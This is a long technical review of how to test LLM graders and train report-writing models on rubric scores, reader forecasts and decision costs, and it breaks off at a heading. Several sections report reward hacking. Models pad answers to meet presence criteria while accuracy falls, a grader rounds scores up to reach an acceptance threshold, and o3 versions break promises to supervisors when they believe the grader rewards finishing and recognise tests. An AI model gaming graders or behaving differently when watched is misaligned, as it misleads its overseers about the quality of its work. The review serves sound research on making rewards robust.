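A good first check is to give the grader matched pairs of answers that differ only in confidence. The evidence should be strong for some pairs and weak for others. If reminders are 10 cents each, the grader should prefer "Reminders will almost certainly pay for themselves" to "Reminders might pay for themselves". If reminders and evening appointments began in the same month, it should prefer the second version, because their effects are hard to separate. A grader that always prefers the same tone will get one of these cases wrong. The developer should also present each pair in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*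 (2026) found that even one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

The second check is to plant unsupported recommendations in sound reports, for example by adding "Hire a permanent second cook" to the café owner's report. The developer records how many of these the grader catches and how often it flags the original reports. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses the same approach to test judges of research agents, planting failures in both the research process and the final result.

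Planting overreaching recommendations in the test makes up for their rarity, but the test still needs a fair number of them. If a grader catches 27 of 30, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where overreach may be rarer than in the test. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations overreach, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about a third of its flags would be right.

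The developer should check the grader's score as well as its comments. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model that audited research files flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23, it rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. To fix this, the developer should have the model list the faults and a program calculate the score.

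A third check is to compare the grader with one from another model family, partly because models may favour text they generated. Disagreements show where people should look, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because graders can make the same mistakes. For example, three models that all favour concrete advice would tend to approve it even when the evidence doesn't support it. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for graders with correlated errors, and with a correlation of 0.5 the majority is right only about 82% of the time.

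Finally, experts should grade a sample without seeing the model's verdicts. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a model's scores and reasoning and called 97.5% of them reasonable, but they might have given quite different scores on their own. Model graders shouldn't see other people's opinions either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but still gave the work a failing grade after reading a false verdict from a supposed expert.

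The experts' sample should include plenty of answers that the grader approved, because any overreach it missed will be among them. At least two experts should grade each answer, so that the developer can tell the grader's mistakes from cases where experts disagree. The developer also needs to repeat these checks during training, since a model that learns from the grader's scores may find weaknesses in the grader that the original tests did not cover.

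## Training on rubric scores and on the quality of decisions

Once a grader has passed these checks, a developer can use it to train the model. The developer can reward reports for the criteria they meet or for what a reader can do after reading them, such as make an accurate forecast or choose the better option.

### From a rubric score to an update

Shao and colleagues score a report with this formula:

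score = (sum of each criterion's weight × its mark) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Each mark is 0, 0.5 or 1, and faults have negative weights. The score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights, so a report with every merit and no faults scores 1, and one whose faults outweigh its merits scores below 0.

For the clinic's reminders, a rubric might give up to 10 points, with 5 for advising against a rollout, 4 for showing that it would lose about 40 cents per appointment, and 1 for a correct break-even point. It might deduct 5 for recommending a rollout without comparing the gain with the cost.

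Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns such scores into training in three steps.

1. The model writes several reports on the same question and the grader scores them. Shao and colleagues use eight reports per question, and Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, use four.
2. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the report's "advantage".
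3. The update makes the text of reports with positive advantages more likely, and the text of the others less likely. Limits on each update, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep the changes small.

The table shows one round with four reports. Their average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.59.

| Report | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against a rollout, shows the loss and gives a break-even point | 5 + 4 + 1 | 1.0 | +1.19 |
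| Advises against a rollout and compares cost with gain, but gives no figure (half marks) | 5 + 2 | 0.7 | +0.68 |
| Gives only the attendance figures | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Recommends a rollout because attendance rose | −5 | −0.5 | −1.36 |

The advantage applies to the whole report, so if a report describes a trial accurately and then gives bad advice, the update makes the accurate description less likely too. This effect should average out over many rounds, but the model learns slowly when only one paragraph needs to change.

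A bigger problem is that GRPO only compares reports with each other. If all four recommend a rollout and score −0.5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If one of them also mentions a correct break-even point, it scores −0.4 and its advantage is +1.73. This is larger than the fully warranted report's advantage in the table, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the difference in scores.

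This kind of training can reinforce sound advice only if the model already gives it at least occasionally. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on worked examples. Shao and colleagues used about 16,000 examples written by GPT-5 and found that skipping this stage gave worse results. For advice, some examples should recommend against acting, and some should make no recommendation.

### Where the criteria come from

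Training needs rubrics for thousands of questions, far more than experts could write at 28 hours per task.

For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues had a model search the web for each question and write criteria from what it found. These criteria stay in place throughout training, while a second set changes along with the model being trained. In each round, the rubric writer reads all eight reports together, then adds positive criteria for strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover and negative ones for faults such as copied passages. A program discards any criteria in the second set on which all the reports got the same mark, and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those on which the marks vary most.

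The changing criteria raised the average score by up to two points. When the criteria were fixed in a shorter experiment, the ones based on a search raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7. A general rubric, which asked for things like thorough discussion and few factual errors, barely changed it (54.8). Criteria specific to the question therefore seem to matter, though the differences are small.

Discarding criteria that give every report the same score is efficient, but it could remove an important one. If all eight reports recommend the rollout, they all get the same score on "advises against a rollout", so the program would drop that criterion. Training returned to each question about 14 times, and the criterion would be missing the next time the question came up unless the rubric writer wrote it again. A developer training a model to give advice should keep such criteria in the permanent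 set.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes another method, which uses people's choices between reports to train a model to write rubrics, also with GRPO. Sixteen experts compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the preferred report. A rubric earned a point if a grader using it gave the preferred report the higher score, and lost a point if not. A separate model judged whether the rubric was coherent and covered the question, and badly formatted rubrics lost a further point.

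These rubrics predicted the experts' choices on new pairs better than general or prompted rubrics. Research agents trained on them also improved on DeepResearch Bench, the predecessor of DeepResearch Bench II, whether they used a simple search loop or a more elaborate workflow. However, the researchers had removed reports with obvious errors or shallow reasoning before the experts saw them. The remaining pairs may include few clear contrasts between supported and unsupported advice, which would make it hard for a rubric writer to learn the difference.

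Both methods begin with a question and work out what a good answer would contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with the evidence and derives both the question and the criteria from it. A model picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into ever narrower sub-questions, keeping only those that the retrieved documents can answer. The resulting tree has about 54 nodes. The model then merges a few of the narrowest sub-questions into one research question and writes roughly seven criteria from the same material. A second model checks whether the question, evidence and criteria fit together. It revised 91.5% of the examples and rejected 7.9%, which left 9,064.

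The clinic's test cases also start from the solution, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the evidence supports.

DeepRubric's model averaged 68.3 on three tests after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. An intermediate version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU-hours, about 13 times as many. The final version took 27,000 GPU-hours and averages 69.8 on the same tests. GPU-hours are also hard to compare because the two projects used different chips, and DR Tulu's training had to wait for live search services while DeepRubric's searched local copies. The number of reports each model wrote during training is a fairer measure, and DeepRubric's model wrote about a seventh as many (71,680 against 486,400).

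Zhu and colleagues also tested their rubrics by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors and checking whether the original scored higher than the altered version. It did in 93.9% of cases with DeepRubric's criteria, compared with 86.8% for criteria that a model wrote from the question and search results. Someone could easily repeat the test with altered recommendations instead of altered facts. About 42% of DeepRubric's criteria concern reasoning, such as comparisons and conclusions, but the grader has to judge these without supporting documents.

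The two projects had opposite results when they tested searching before writing criteria from a question. Searching helped by 1.1 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and hurt by 1.5 points in Zhu and colleagues'. Both differences are small, so it would be unwise to choose a method based on either result alone.

Deep Research as Rubric uses a research agent to work out how to grade an answer. The agent searches for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, and a language model turns its notes into separate yes-or-no criteria. Mei and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 examples. With criteria written by GPT-5, the trained model's score rose from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench and from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of academic questions.

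They also report beating DR Tulu, which used 25 times as much training data. But DR Tulu scored 35.5 on DeepResearch Bench in their tests, which used a simulated search engine. In its developers' tests it scored 45.4, which would put it ahead.

Every criterion in this method has the same weight, including prohibitions such as "should not claim…". GPT-5's rubrics contain about 24 criteria on average, so a report that violates one prohibition loses about 4% of the score. A report could therefore make a recommendation that would seriously harm a reader who followed it and still score about 96%. Many of the published criteria also begin with "Mentions" or "References", so they check whether the report includes something.

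Mei and colleagues also let the model write its own rubrics, train on them and repeat. This worked for two or three rounds. When they continued with a larger model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. The share of rewards at or near the top or bottom of the scale had risen from 5% to 20% one round earlier, which was the warning sign.

### Did the analysis and advice improve?

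The table shows what each method improved. DeepResearch Bench gives separate scores for depth, comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability. For DR Tulu and DeepRubric, the gains are relative to the same model after fine-tuning on worked examples.

| Method | Analysis | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Depth up 9.2 points, comprehensiveness up 7.9 | Indirect evidence: up 14.7 points on medical conversations |
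| Rubrics learned from preferences | Higher overall score on DeepResearch Bench | Not measured separately |
| DeepRubric | Depth up 5.8 points, comprehensiveness up 7.9 | Not measured separately |
| Deep Research as Rubric | Higher overall scores, which Mei and colleagues attribute to better coverage | Not measured separately |

The gains go beyond format and coverage, though DR Tulu's biggest improvement was in citation precision, which rose by 25 points. A higher depth score is encouraging, but it comes from a model's judgment of the whole report, and a report can seem deep while recommending something its evidence doesn't support.

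The best evidence on advice comes from HealthBench, where models answer questions based on conversations between doctors and patients. Its rubrics subtract points for harmful responses. DR Tulu's score rose from 38.1 to 52.8, but the score covers both information and recommendations, so we can't tell how much the recommendations improved.

Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions that help specialists decide whether a gene variant could be treated. It was competitive with GPT-5 and Gemini on the quality and support of its evidence, but those models got more of the final answers right. In one published example, DR Tulu's answer explained how a variant probably causes disease, stated that it had found no direct measurements, and listed the laboratory tests that would settle the question. A rubric for advice should reward this sort of answer. However, the test for combining evidence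 is another presence criterion, because it requires only one statement about how sources relate to each other.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward a text according to how good people's forecasts are after reading it. For example, a doctor might read a note, forecast what is wrong with the patient and choose a treatment. Ideally, developers would reward the note according to how the treatment turned out, but tracing outcomes back to a text is difficult, so Band and colleagues use the forecast instead.

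The goal is for readers' forecasts to be calibrated. When readers are 60% sure of something, they should be right about 60% of the time. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. If there is a 31% chance that the clinic's reminders will pay for themselves, a reader who believes 31% can expect a score of −0.62. A reader who believes 50% can expect −0.69, and one who believes 90% can expect −1.62. Believing the true probability always gives the best expected score, so a model gains nothing by making readers more confident than they should be.

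In the first stage of training, the model writes many paragraphs on the same question, and a stronger model summarises them with confidence levels that reflect how often each claim appears. If nine paragraphs in ten name the same band, the summary might include "I'm 90% sure it was Alt-J". The model learns to write like these summaries. In the second stage, small models act as the reader, listing the possible answers in each of the model's paragraphs and giving each answer a probability. Reinforcement learning then rewards the paragraph according to the logarithmic score of those probabilities.

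Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and compared it with a version trained only to give correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| Test | Calibration error, trained for correctness | Calibration error, trained for forecasts | Accuracy, trained for correctness | Accuracy, trained for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
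| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.116 | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 0.367 | 0.108 | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| Science exams, simulated readers | 0.439 | 0.213 | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 0.620 | 0.342 | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| Biographies, scored claim by claim | 0.601 | 0.266 | 39.9% | 46.8% |

The calibration gap for human readers fell from 40 percentage points to 12, with no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on subjects and tasks that weren't in the training data, although the gap on biomedical questions was still large, at 34 points. Accuracy on biographies improved partly because the model made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

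Calibration helps with decisions because a reader with calibrated forecasts can estimate the average loss from each way of choosing, and will do best by picking the option with the lowest expected loss. Band and colleagues prove versions of this for several kinds of calibration, with weaker guarantees for weaker kinds.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If reminders are worthwhile in 31% of clinics, a report that gives every clinic a 31% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help any clinic find out whether reminders would be worthwhile there. The logarithmic score partly addresses this because it is higher for forecasts that correctly distinguish between clinics.

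The results also apply only partly to research reports. Llama 2 is an old model, many of its confidence statements were plain percentages, and readers were instructed to ignore what they already knew. The most important limit is that the method trains the model to convey what is probably true, so readers still have to weigh the consequences of each choice for themselves and draw the implication.

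### Training models to act on their own beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) train models on that last step. They gave six small models 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student has passed none of his courses, and the model must decide whether to offer him academic support.

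They first asked each model five times for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out, and averaged the answers. These prompts didn't mention any decision. In a new session, they gave the model the same evidence together with the costs of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act when needed. They used five pairs of costs and described each pair in eight ways, for instance as an insurance policy or a bet.

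Acting is the better choice when the probability is at least

cost of acting unnecessarily ÷ (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of failing to act)

If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the college should step in whenever the probability of dropout is above about 9%. The clinic's 5-point threshold follows from the same formula. A reminder that makes no difference wastes $2. Failing to send one that would have worked loses $38, the cost of the missed visit minus the cost of the reminder, so the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 5%.

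When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also changed their probabilities, even though the evidence was the same.

Yamin and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning the models on examples rather than by reinforcement learning. Each example paired the model's own original probability with the action it implied. Some models learned to give short answers and others to write out the calculation. Among those that wrote out the calculation, the three most capable misapplied the costs in less than 2% of cases when the descriptions were of a familiar kind. They did less well with unfamiliar descriptions, on which three models did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step. This suggests that they had partly learned the formats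 instead of the rule.

A second experiment withheld one or both costs in half of the cases and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how long the intervention takes. The right response in those cases was to give the probability, name what was missing and make no decision. Without training, models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in 11 to 43% of all cases.

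Training fixed this, but the models that were best at spotting incomplete cases made more mistakes on complete ones than models trained only to decide. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. The first either names the missing cost or passes the case to the second, which only makes decisions.

| System | Correctly identifies missing costs | Wrong decisions on complete cases | Gets the whole case right |
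|---|---|---|---|
| One model, short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One model, written reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than short answers for every model |
| Gate and separate decision model | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

For the sixth model, the combination came within two points of the single model with short answers.

The gate would be useful in a research assistant, but it is too strict for good advice. If the clinic's case omits the cost of a missed visit, these models learn to withhold a decision instead of giving the $50 threshold. If a reminder costs 10 cents, the threshold falls to $2.50, and almost any clinic could decide without knowing exactly what a missed visit costs. A better gate would check whether any plausible value of the missing number would change the choice.

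The training also makes a model's decisions coherent with its estimates, even when those estimates are wrong. If a model wrongly estimates that a student has a 2% chance of dropping out, it will not intervene. The gate doesn't detect other kinds of missing information either, such as whether reminders or evening appointments caused the rise in attendance. Larger models may gain less from the training because they are already fairly coherent.

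### How the two routes compare

| | Rubric scores | Readers' forecasts | Coherent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 750 to 27,000 GPU-hours for DeepRubric and DR Tulu | One paragraph per answer, with small models as readers | Fine-tuning on a single GPU |
| Known outcomes | Not needed | Needs the correct answer to each question | Not needed, but the costs must be stated |
| Open-ended advice | Can credit any option or condition that the rubric allows for | Only questions with a definite answer | Only a choice between two actions |

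The costs aren't directly comparable, because the rubric projects trained models to search and write whole reports, while the others trained models on much simpler tasks. Training a research assistant to produce calibrated reports would cost much more than training a small model to write paragraphs about trivia.

Rubrics are the only one of these methods that can handle a question like "What should we do about missed appointments?", where part of the skill is thinking of options. But a rubric score depends on what the rubric writer considered good advice. The log score depends on the correct answer instead, but most advice never gets a correct answer to be scored against. The simplest compromise is to use the stricter methods for the parts of a report that allow them, such as probabilities and break-even points, and a rubric for the rest.

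Developers could also reward decisions more directly by giving the same report to simulated readers with different costs. Suppose a reminder costs $2 and actually raises attendance by 4 percentage points, and a missed visit costs three clinics $20, $40 and $90 respectively. If all three follow the advice "send reminders", they lose $1.20, lose $0.40 and gain $1.60 per appointment, an average of zero. "Don't send reminders" also averages zero. "Send them if a missed visit costs you more than $50" leads only the third clinic to act, and the average gain is 53 cents. The conditional implication therefore earns a higher reward than either firm recommendation, without anyone writing a criterion for it.

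None of these studies tried this, and it would work only if the simulated readers made the same mistakes as a busy clinic manager. A simulated reader that is good at arithmetic would do just as well with "reminders raise attendance by 4 points", because it could work out the threshold itself, so training would not reward the model for drawing the implication. A developer would have to study real managers to find out which mistakes they make.

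## How a reward for actionability can produce unsupported recommendations

Most developers will keep training with rubrics until they can reward the decisions readers make. A rubric that gives points for advice that is easy to act on gives them even when the evidence doesn't support the advice, unless another part of the score prevents this.

### Two memos about the clinic's reminders

Suppose a rubric has five presence criteria. A memo earns one point each for an action, an actor, a timeline, a quantified benefit, and a list of steps. A model writes two memos about the clinic's reminders.

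The rollout memo reads, "The practice manager should introduce reminders for all patients by 1 March. Attendance will rise by 4 percentage points. Sign the supplier's contract, upload the phone numbers and switch the service on."

The conditional memo reads, "The practice manager shouldn't send reminders to everyone at $2 each. Holding off saves about 40 cents per appointment. Reminders would pay for themselves if they cost less than $1.60 each or if a missed visit costs more than $50."

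The rollout memo scores 5 out of 5, although a clinic that followed it should expect to lose money. The conditional memo is sound but scores 3, because it has no timeline or steps. The model could add these ("Ask for a cheaper quote by Friday"), but the two memos would then tie, so training still wouldn't favour the conditional one.

If the developer subtracts *w* points for an unsupported recommendation, the rollout memo scores 5 − *w*, which is lower than the other memo's score only if *w* is greater than 2. If the grader catches the fault only with probability *p*, the rollout memo scores 5 − *pw* on average, so *w* must exceed 2/*p*. The penalty must therefore be above 4 if the grader catches half the cases, and above 10 if it catches two in ten, which is twice the memo's maximum score.

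With GRPO, even a huge penalty may not be enough, because the method divides the scores by their spread. In a group of two, with one memo of each kind, the higher-scoring memo gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is one point or a hundred. The conditional memo then gets the higher advantage on average only if the grader catches the fault more than half the time. In a group of eight, with four memos of each kind, the grader has to catch the fault about a quarter of the time, however large the penalty.

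A gate sets the score to zero when the grader catches the fault. The rollout memo then gets 0, while the conditional memo gets 0.6 (three points out of five). When the grader misses the fault, the rollout memo still gets full marks, so the conditional memo scores higher on average only if the grader catches the fault more than 40% of the time.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in real training runs, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

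Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10 points and all three models reject 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under the weak grader, the rate rose about as much for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter model.

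The rate reflects random grader errors as well as reward hacking. A careless grader sometimes changes its verdict at random, and these changes make up a larger share of the new credits once the model stops improving. But the model also got worse on a separate test, HealthBench. Under the weak grader, its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7, while under the stronger grader it ended at 31.6.

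Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The table applies each kind to the clinic.

| Grader's error | Share | How it could happen with a memo on reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Credits an answer that meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the expected loss and a break-even price, and the memo gives only the price |
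| Credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | The memo advises against a rollout, and the grader assumes that the writer compared the costs |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | The memo mentions that reminders cost money, and the grader credits it with the 40-cent loss |

In one example, the grader checked that an answer contained a recommendation but not that it explained why the recommendation was necessary. Missing reasons, contrasts and qualifiers made up 16.6% of all errors. When a grader ignores the reason, a criterion meant to test whether a recommendation is supported tests only whether the answer contains one.

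A better grader doesn't solve the whole problem. After the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers about one point more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and almost three points less concise.

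About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on presence criteria, which check whether an answer includes particular content, and 3.6% was on whether the content was correct. Training raised the share of presence criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria for correctness and for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length.

The comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the damage, because its judges were instructed to mark conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The damage was also smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

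*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a steeper decline. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" uses criteria specific to each question, much like the training reward. "Appropriateness" uses criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

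To find out which changes affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the last two effects are no bigger than noise. A model could omit the most important recommendation, name one extra relevant item without analysing it, and still gain more than six points.

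The researchers blame the drop in appropriateness on adding up points, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria. When they grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Adding up points therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it matters more than length, since answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1.

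The harm isn't universal. In writing tasks, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

### How far this applies to actionability

These two studies rewarded coverage in medicine and science, not actionability itself. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without a reward for actionability and compared how many unsupported recommendations each version made.

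The closest case is *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the financial software company Intuit. It describes training a 27-billion-parameter model to read a business's accounts and make one recommendation for raising gross profit. The grader checks ten criteria. Several reward actionability, such as naming a specific vendor or account, quantifying the expected impact, and being "implementable immediately without further analysis". Others concern whether the advice is supported, such as whether every stated fact comes from the accounts. The reward is zero if the advice would seriously harm the business.

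Training raised the rubric score from 8.5 to 9.5 out of 10. To check whether the model had merely adapted to the grader, the researchers matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions and used past records to estimate how that action affects gross-profit growth in similar businesses. The average estimated effect rose from 0.017 to 0.023, and the share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect fell from 19.4% to 15.5%. So a reward that includes actionability doesn't necessarily make advice worse, at least when the rubric also checks support.

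This audit covers the type of action, but not whether the accounts supported it. The records don't come from an experiment, so an action could look profitable because thriving businesses tend to take it. Nobody removed the actionability criteria to measure their effect.

The results for the models without this training are less reassuring. The untrained version of Intuit's model came last of six on the rubric but second on estimated profit. Claude Opus 4.5 came third on the rubric and last on profit, with a slightly negative estimate. Ben Shoham and colleagues conclude that well-formed advice and profitable advice are different things. Their rubric would also work badly for the clinic, because "Find out what a missed visit costs you" would lose the point for immediate action, while a rollout that lost $4,000 a year probably wouldn't be harmful enough to trigger the gate.

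Two projects on peer review reward actionability more directly. *RbtAct* (2026) trains a model to favour the kind of review comments that led authors to change their papers or promise changes. Both human and model graders rated its comments as more actionable and specific than those of competing systems. But authors sometimes run an unnecessary experiment to satisfy a reviewer, so acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was right.

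*ActReview* (2026) separates the diagnosis of a weakness from the suggested revision and trains its model on rubric scores. The model beat earlier specialised systems on both actionability and grounding. This is evidence that improving one doesn't have to worsen the other, though "grounding" can mean merely that a comment refers to a particular part of the paper, as it does in RevUtil.

The mechanism very likely carries over from coverage to actionability. "Names an action, an actor and a time" is a presence criterion, and a model can meet it far more easily than most of the medical criteria. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the trained models in the medical studies wrote long answers full of extra claims, whereas a memo can name an action in a single sentence. The models were also small, and many of the graders were weak. A rubric that rewards actionability without checking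 support will probably produce some unsupported recommendations, but a developer can't use these studies to predict how many.

### When a model acts on what it thinks the grader wants

A model can learn a habit that scores well without representing the grader. Some models do represent the grader and act on what they believe it rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

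They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

The version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap also widened, on average, in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks.

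The study concerns one model family and mostly coding, and nobody has run the same test on advice. If the result also holds for advice, a model that has inferred that graders like firm recommendations could keep giving them to a user who asked for caution. Testing might not reveal this, since Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of this kind and chose the answer they expected to look good. Developers should therefore check advice on ordinary requests as well as on obvious test cases.

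### Remedies and what they cost

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its points. The action has to share a group with the calculation that supports it, but if all five criteria for the clinic's memos formed one group, the conditional memo would score zero for lacking a timeline and steps.

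*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This would not let the conditional memo outscore the rollout memo, which meets all five criteria and so wins or ties on any selection of them. If the penalty for unsupported advice can also be left out, the rollout memo will win in many of the steps that omit it, so developers should exempt that penalty from dropout.

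The same study found that giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differ most led to a lower score on a hard medical test than leaving the weights unchanged (27.0 against 28.2). DR Tulu's training also favours the criteria on which marks vary most, but it keeps rewriting the criteria, which may limit the harm.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the answer fails the user. A third then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses at least one point. This search should find answers like the rollout memo, but one lost point isn't enough. If the revision changes "names an action" to "names the action with the best expected result at the stated costs", the rollout memo falls to 4 points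 and still outscores the conditional memo, which gets 3.

Developers can also use a stronger grader or stop training earlier. To decide when to stop, Mahmoud and colleagues show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires, and training should stop when the gap stops shrinking.

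| Remedy | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Appropriateness of 36.8, against 26.0 with ordinary rubric training, and slightly better coverage | One rewrite of each rubric before training. Appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1 |
| Rubric Dropout, leaving out half the criteria | Higher scores from a stronger judge late in training, by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science | No extra grading. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout |
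| RubricArmor | Rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the next-best method. Models trained on them did best on 13 of 15 measures | Up to seven rounds of model calls per question. Mistakes about which answers are bad can end up in the rubric |
| Stronger grader | The fall in overall quality shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science, on a seven-point scale | A strong judge can cost 20 times as much as a cheap one |
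| Early stopping | Training stopped within 0.13% of the best score the panel gave | Shows when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is any good |

A gate makes support a condition for earning points across the whole answer. None of these remedies does this, though *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) comes close. It marks each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the content it requires and supports that content, and counts only the lowest of the three marks. It also caps the total score according to how well the answer's claims as a whole are supported. Models trained this way beat models trained with ordinary rubrics by 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. Fan and Yoon also revised the rubrics during training and added cases with one fact changed, so the gain can't be credited to the cap alone.

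*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a softer gate for customer-support agents. A reward that balanced precision (the share of claims that are supported) against coverage had left many false claims in the agents' answers, so the researchers made the core of the new reward precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage). If only half of an answer's claims are supported, this core can't exceed 0.5, however much the answer covers.

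By contrast, *Loyal Agents* (2026) adds a score for the decision to a score for the reasons. The total ranges from −1 to 1, with the right decision worth 1.5 points and faithful reasons worth up to 0.5. An agent that reaches the right decision with "minor overreach" in every reason loses at most a quarter of a point. That penalty is reasonable when the right decision is known, but it would do little to discourage overreach in open-ended advice.

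Strict gates can also weaken the training signal. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, about two-thirds of the groups of attempts had identical rewards within the group, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO. A gate is therefore more useful once the model already gives supported advice some of the time.

### When penalties discourage useful advice

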